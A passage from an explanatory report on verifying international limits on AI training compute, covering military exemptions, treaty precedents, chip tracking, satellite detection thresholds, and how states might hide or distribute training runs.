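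A military exemption could undermine a training limit. If a treaty capped runs at 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted military computing, El Capitan could carry out five runs of that size in a year without inspection. A government could also move a civilian developer's run onto an exempt cluster. About 8,000 H100s could perform one such run in a year, so the treaty would have to limit the exemption to fewer chips than that or give inspectors some access to military sites.

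Nuclear treaties are a discouraging precedent for the United States and China. As recognized nuclear-weapon states, both choose which sites to offer for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the American agreement excludes activities with "direct national security significance". Most other countries must declare all their nuclear material. They can still withdraw some from inspection for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine reactors, although none did so in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 50 years. If an AI treaty copied this exemption, a government could withdraw chips for "intelligence analysis" and train a model on them.

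The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't exempt military sites. Its inspectors monitored the destruction of American chemical weapons at army depots until the work ended in 2023. Military sites are also open to challenge inspections, under the same managed access as any other site.

Under New START, inspectors visited missile bases and counted warheads, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. Inspectors could similarly count the chips in a military cluster and read its power meter without seeing any code. That would be enough to check a limit on the cluster's size or an agreement to keep it switched off. But unlike a limit on warheads, a limit on training can't be checked by counting, because a count doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or breaking encryption.

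Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because this could make verification much harder. But in October 2025, the US Air Force offered to lease land on five of its bases to companies that wanted to build AI data centers.

### Ten ways to look for undeclared training

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for detecting unauthorized training or data centers, and ways a state might evade each one. A verifier could use the first five without the suspected state's permission. The next three require access to the state's sites, and the last two require agreements about how companies make chips.

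| Method | Possible evasion |
|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | Keep the project small and secret |
| Energy monitoring | Put the data center inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Make chips domestically, or use old ones |
| Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
| Data-center inspections | Hide hardware, or alter the logs |
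| Chip-factory inspections | Hide some of the manufacturing capacity |
| AI-developer inspections | Hide the code, or use an organization not registered as a developer |
| Chip location tracking | Modify the chip, or fake its location |
| Reporting by the chips | Modify the chip's software, or spread the training out |

None of the ten verification methods that Wasil and colleagues considered relies on cloud customer records, although one of them, financial intelligence, would use similar information. The researchers expected a combination of methods to work better than any one alone, since a data center hidden from satellites might still appear in customs data.

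Perhaps the closest precedent for reporting by chips is a line of Nvidia graphics cards designed to detect when someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and to slow down in response. It is not encouraging, because Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the restriction from one model, and miners later found a way around it altogether. A government trying to hide a training run would have far more resources than the miners.

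### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should focus on tracking chips rather than looking for buildings. They think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 AI chips if it had the chips. Such a site needs about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and hundreds of ordinary data centers use more. Most data centers don't do AI work, so inspecting every large one would intrude on many irrelevant sites, including classified government networks. Chip production is easier to watch because fewer than 20 factories make the necessary chips.

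Tracking would begin at the factory, where inspectors would record each chip's serial number, and continue until the chip reached a monitored data center. Nuclear arms control provides a precedent. From 1988 to 2009, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet, and later Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it.

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, divides verification into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, getting new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody monitors. Cloud records help mainly with the first. After comparing eight proposals, the paper concludes that researchers have paid less attention to the other two. It considers the second task fairly manageable, because three companies make the specialized memory that AI chips need and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines.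 If tracking new chips failed, governments could halt production. A halt would be easier to enforce in Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, than in China, which is building its own supply chain and would have to let inspectors in.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a particular owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, about as many as Colossus 2 contains.

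Scher and colleagues would look for the missing chips in the sales records of manufacturers and distributors. They argue that even classified programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. That argument is plausible for Nvidia's chips, but sales records would help less with Huawei's because they are in China.

Inspectors would still have to search known sites for undeclared chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) warns that an operator could mix undeclared chips with declared ones in the same server room, put them in a secret room, or move them during an inspection. Inspectors could count the chips and use cameras to watch areas that supposedly contain none. An operator could also claim to have just shipped out the chips inspectors asked to see, so the rules might require operators to keep chips for a minimum period.

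### The smallest site a verifier could find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually find sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. The table also shows how long a cluster of each size would take, at 40% utilization, to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP or the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

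| H100-equivalents | What an outsider might see | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | A very large power supply and cooling plant | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 289 days |

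Satellites are therefore a reasonable check on a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP if each run takes place at one unconcealed site, because a site too small to find would need most of a year or longer to reach that limit. They are a poor check on a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site with 1,000 chips could exceed in a month.

The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. But as chips become more efficient, a 10-megawatt site will hold more computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an efficiency improvement of about 1.6 times a year, which would quadruple the site's computing power in three years.

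Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding data centers through news, satellite images and earlier research, then studying permits and company disclosures. A secret project would try to leave no such evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult. The state could, for example, generate its own electricity to keep the site out of a utility's records. Sensors can detect vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but only from nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

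Putting the chips under the sea would hide them well once they were running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train on 100,000 H100s this way. Cables could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts required, and the sea would provide cooling. Satellites probably couldn't detect the heat except in shallow, calm water.

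Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, and technicians couldn't easily reach the cluster to reconnect a cable. The state could install many spares, at considerable cost.

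Construction would also be easy to notice, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and they can generally be tracked by their transponders. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or one disguised as a factory more likely.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer can divide a training run among sites that are each too small to find. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Together they would match the largest site in the table, but satellites might miss all of them. The sites would have to exchange model updates, which slows training. Scher and Thiergart think a government that wanted to break a treaty would accept a 30% higher cost. If that 30% were extra training time, the run would take about 38 days instead of 29.

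Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers linked by fast connections. Researchers have also found ways for sites to exchange updates less often, but most of the evidence for these methods comes from smaller experiments. A verifier therefore can't assume that small sites are harmless, even if nobody has yet shown that hundreds of them could train a leading model efficiently.

Low thresholds create an even harder problem. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that Scher and colleagues' draft, which leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, doesn't deal adequately with distributed training. Five groups of 16 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 40% utilization. Slow connections would probably reduce utilization, but even at 20%, ten groups would be enough.

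*The Closing Window* (2026) lists several possible responses, including a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters. In the simplest methods for training over slow connections, each site holds a complete copy of the model. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, and ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so they could hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters. A tighter memory limit would shrink the largest possible model, unless developers found a good way to split one model between sites.

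Governments could also require owners to register smaller clusters, but they would then have to monitor more universities and small firms. Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, although a skilled developer might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for the operation directly. Chip tracking should still help, because a developer who spreads 100,000 chips over 20 sites has to obtain all of them.

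Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips at monitored sites. A group of 128 chips might have fast links within the group but only a slow link to the outside, one that can carry text to users but is too slow to exchange training updates efficiently. A company could then serve a chatbot on its own chips without inspectors having to trust its logs, though the restriction wouldn't affect chips that inspectors hadn't found.

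None of these methods is likely to find clusters below a certain size. Scher isn't aware of any method that could reliably find every cluster with the computing capacity of eight H100s. A cluster that small couldn't train a leading model in a reasonable time, but Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less capacity than that. Researchers using hidden small clusters could therefore keep reducing the computing needed to train a dangerous model, even if no large cluster escaped detection.

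### How cloud records narrow the search

Cloud records can still reduce the number of chips inspectors have to look for. Suppose sales records show that a country has 2 million H100-equivalents. Its companies declare 700,000 in their own data centers and its government declares 100,000, which leaves 1.2 million. If cloud providers can show that customers rented 900,000 of these, inspectors have 300,000 left to find.

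Those 300,000 chips could still perform about 38 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so inspectors could not yet conclude that the country is complying. Having fewer chips to find does make the search more manageable, because inspectors can concentrate on warehouses, resellers and military suppliers instead of investigating every cloud company. But if a provider claims to be renting out chips that it has secretly sent to a military base, inspectors who rely on its records could stop searching too early. They would have to confirm that the 900,000 chips were in the provider's buildings before subtracting them.

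Customer records might also show that a developer is training somewhere else. Suppose a company releases a model whose size and training data imply that training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its cloud accounts could have supplied at most 10²⁶. The gap is too large to be an ordinary estimating error, so the verifier would have good reason to ask where the company did the rest of the training.
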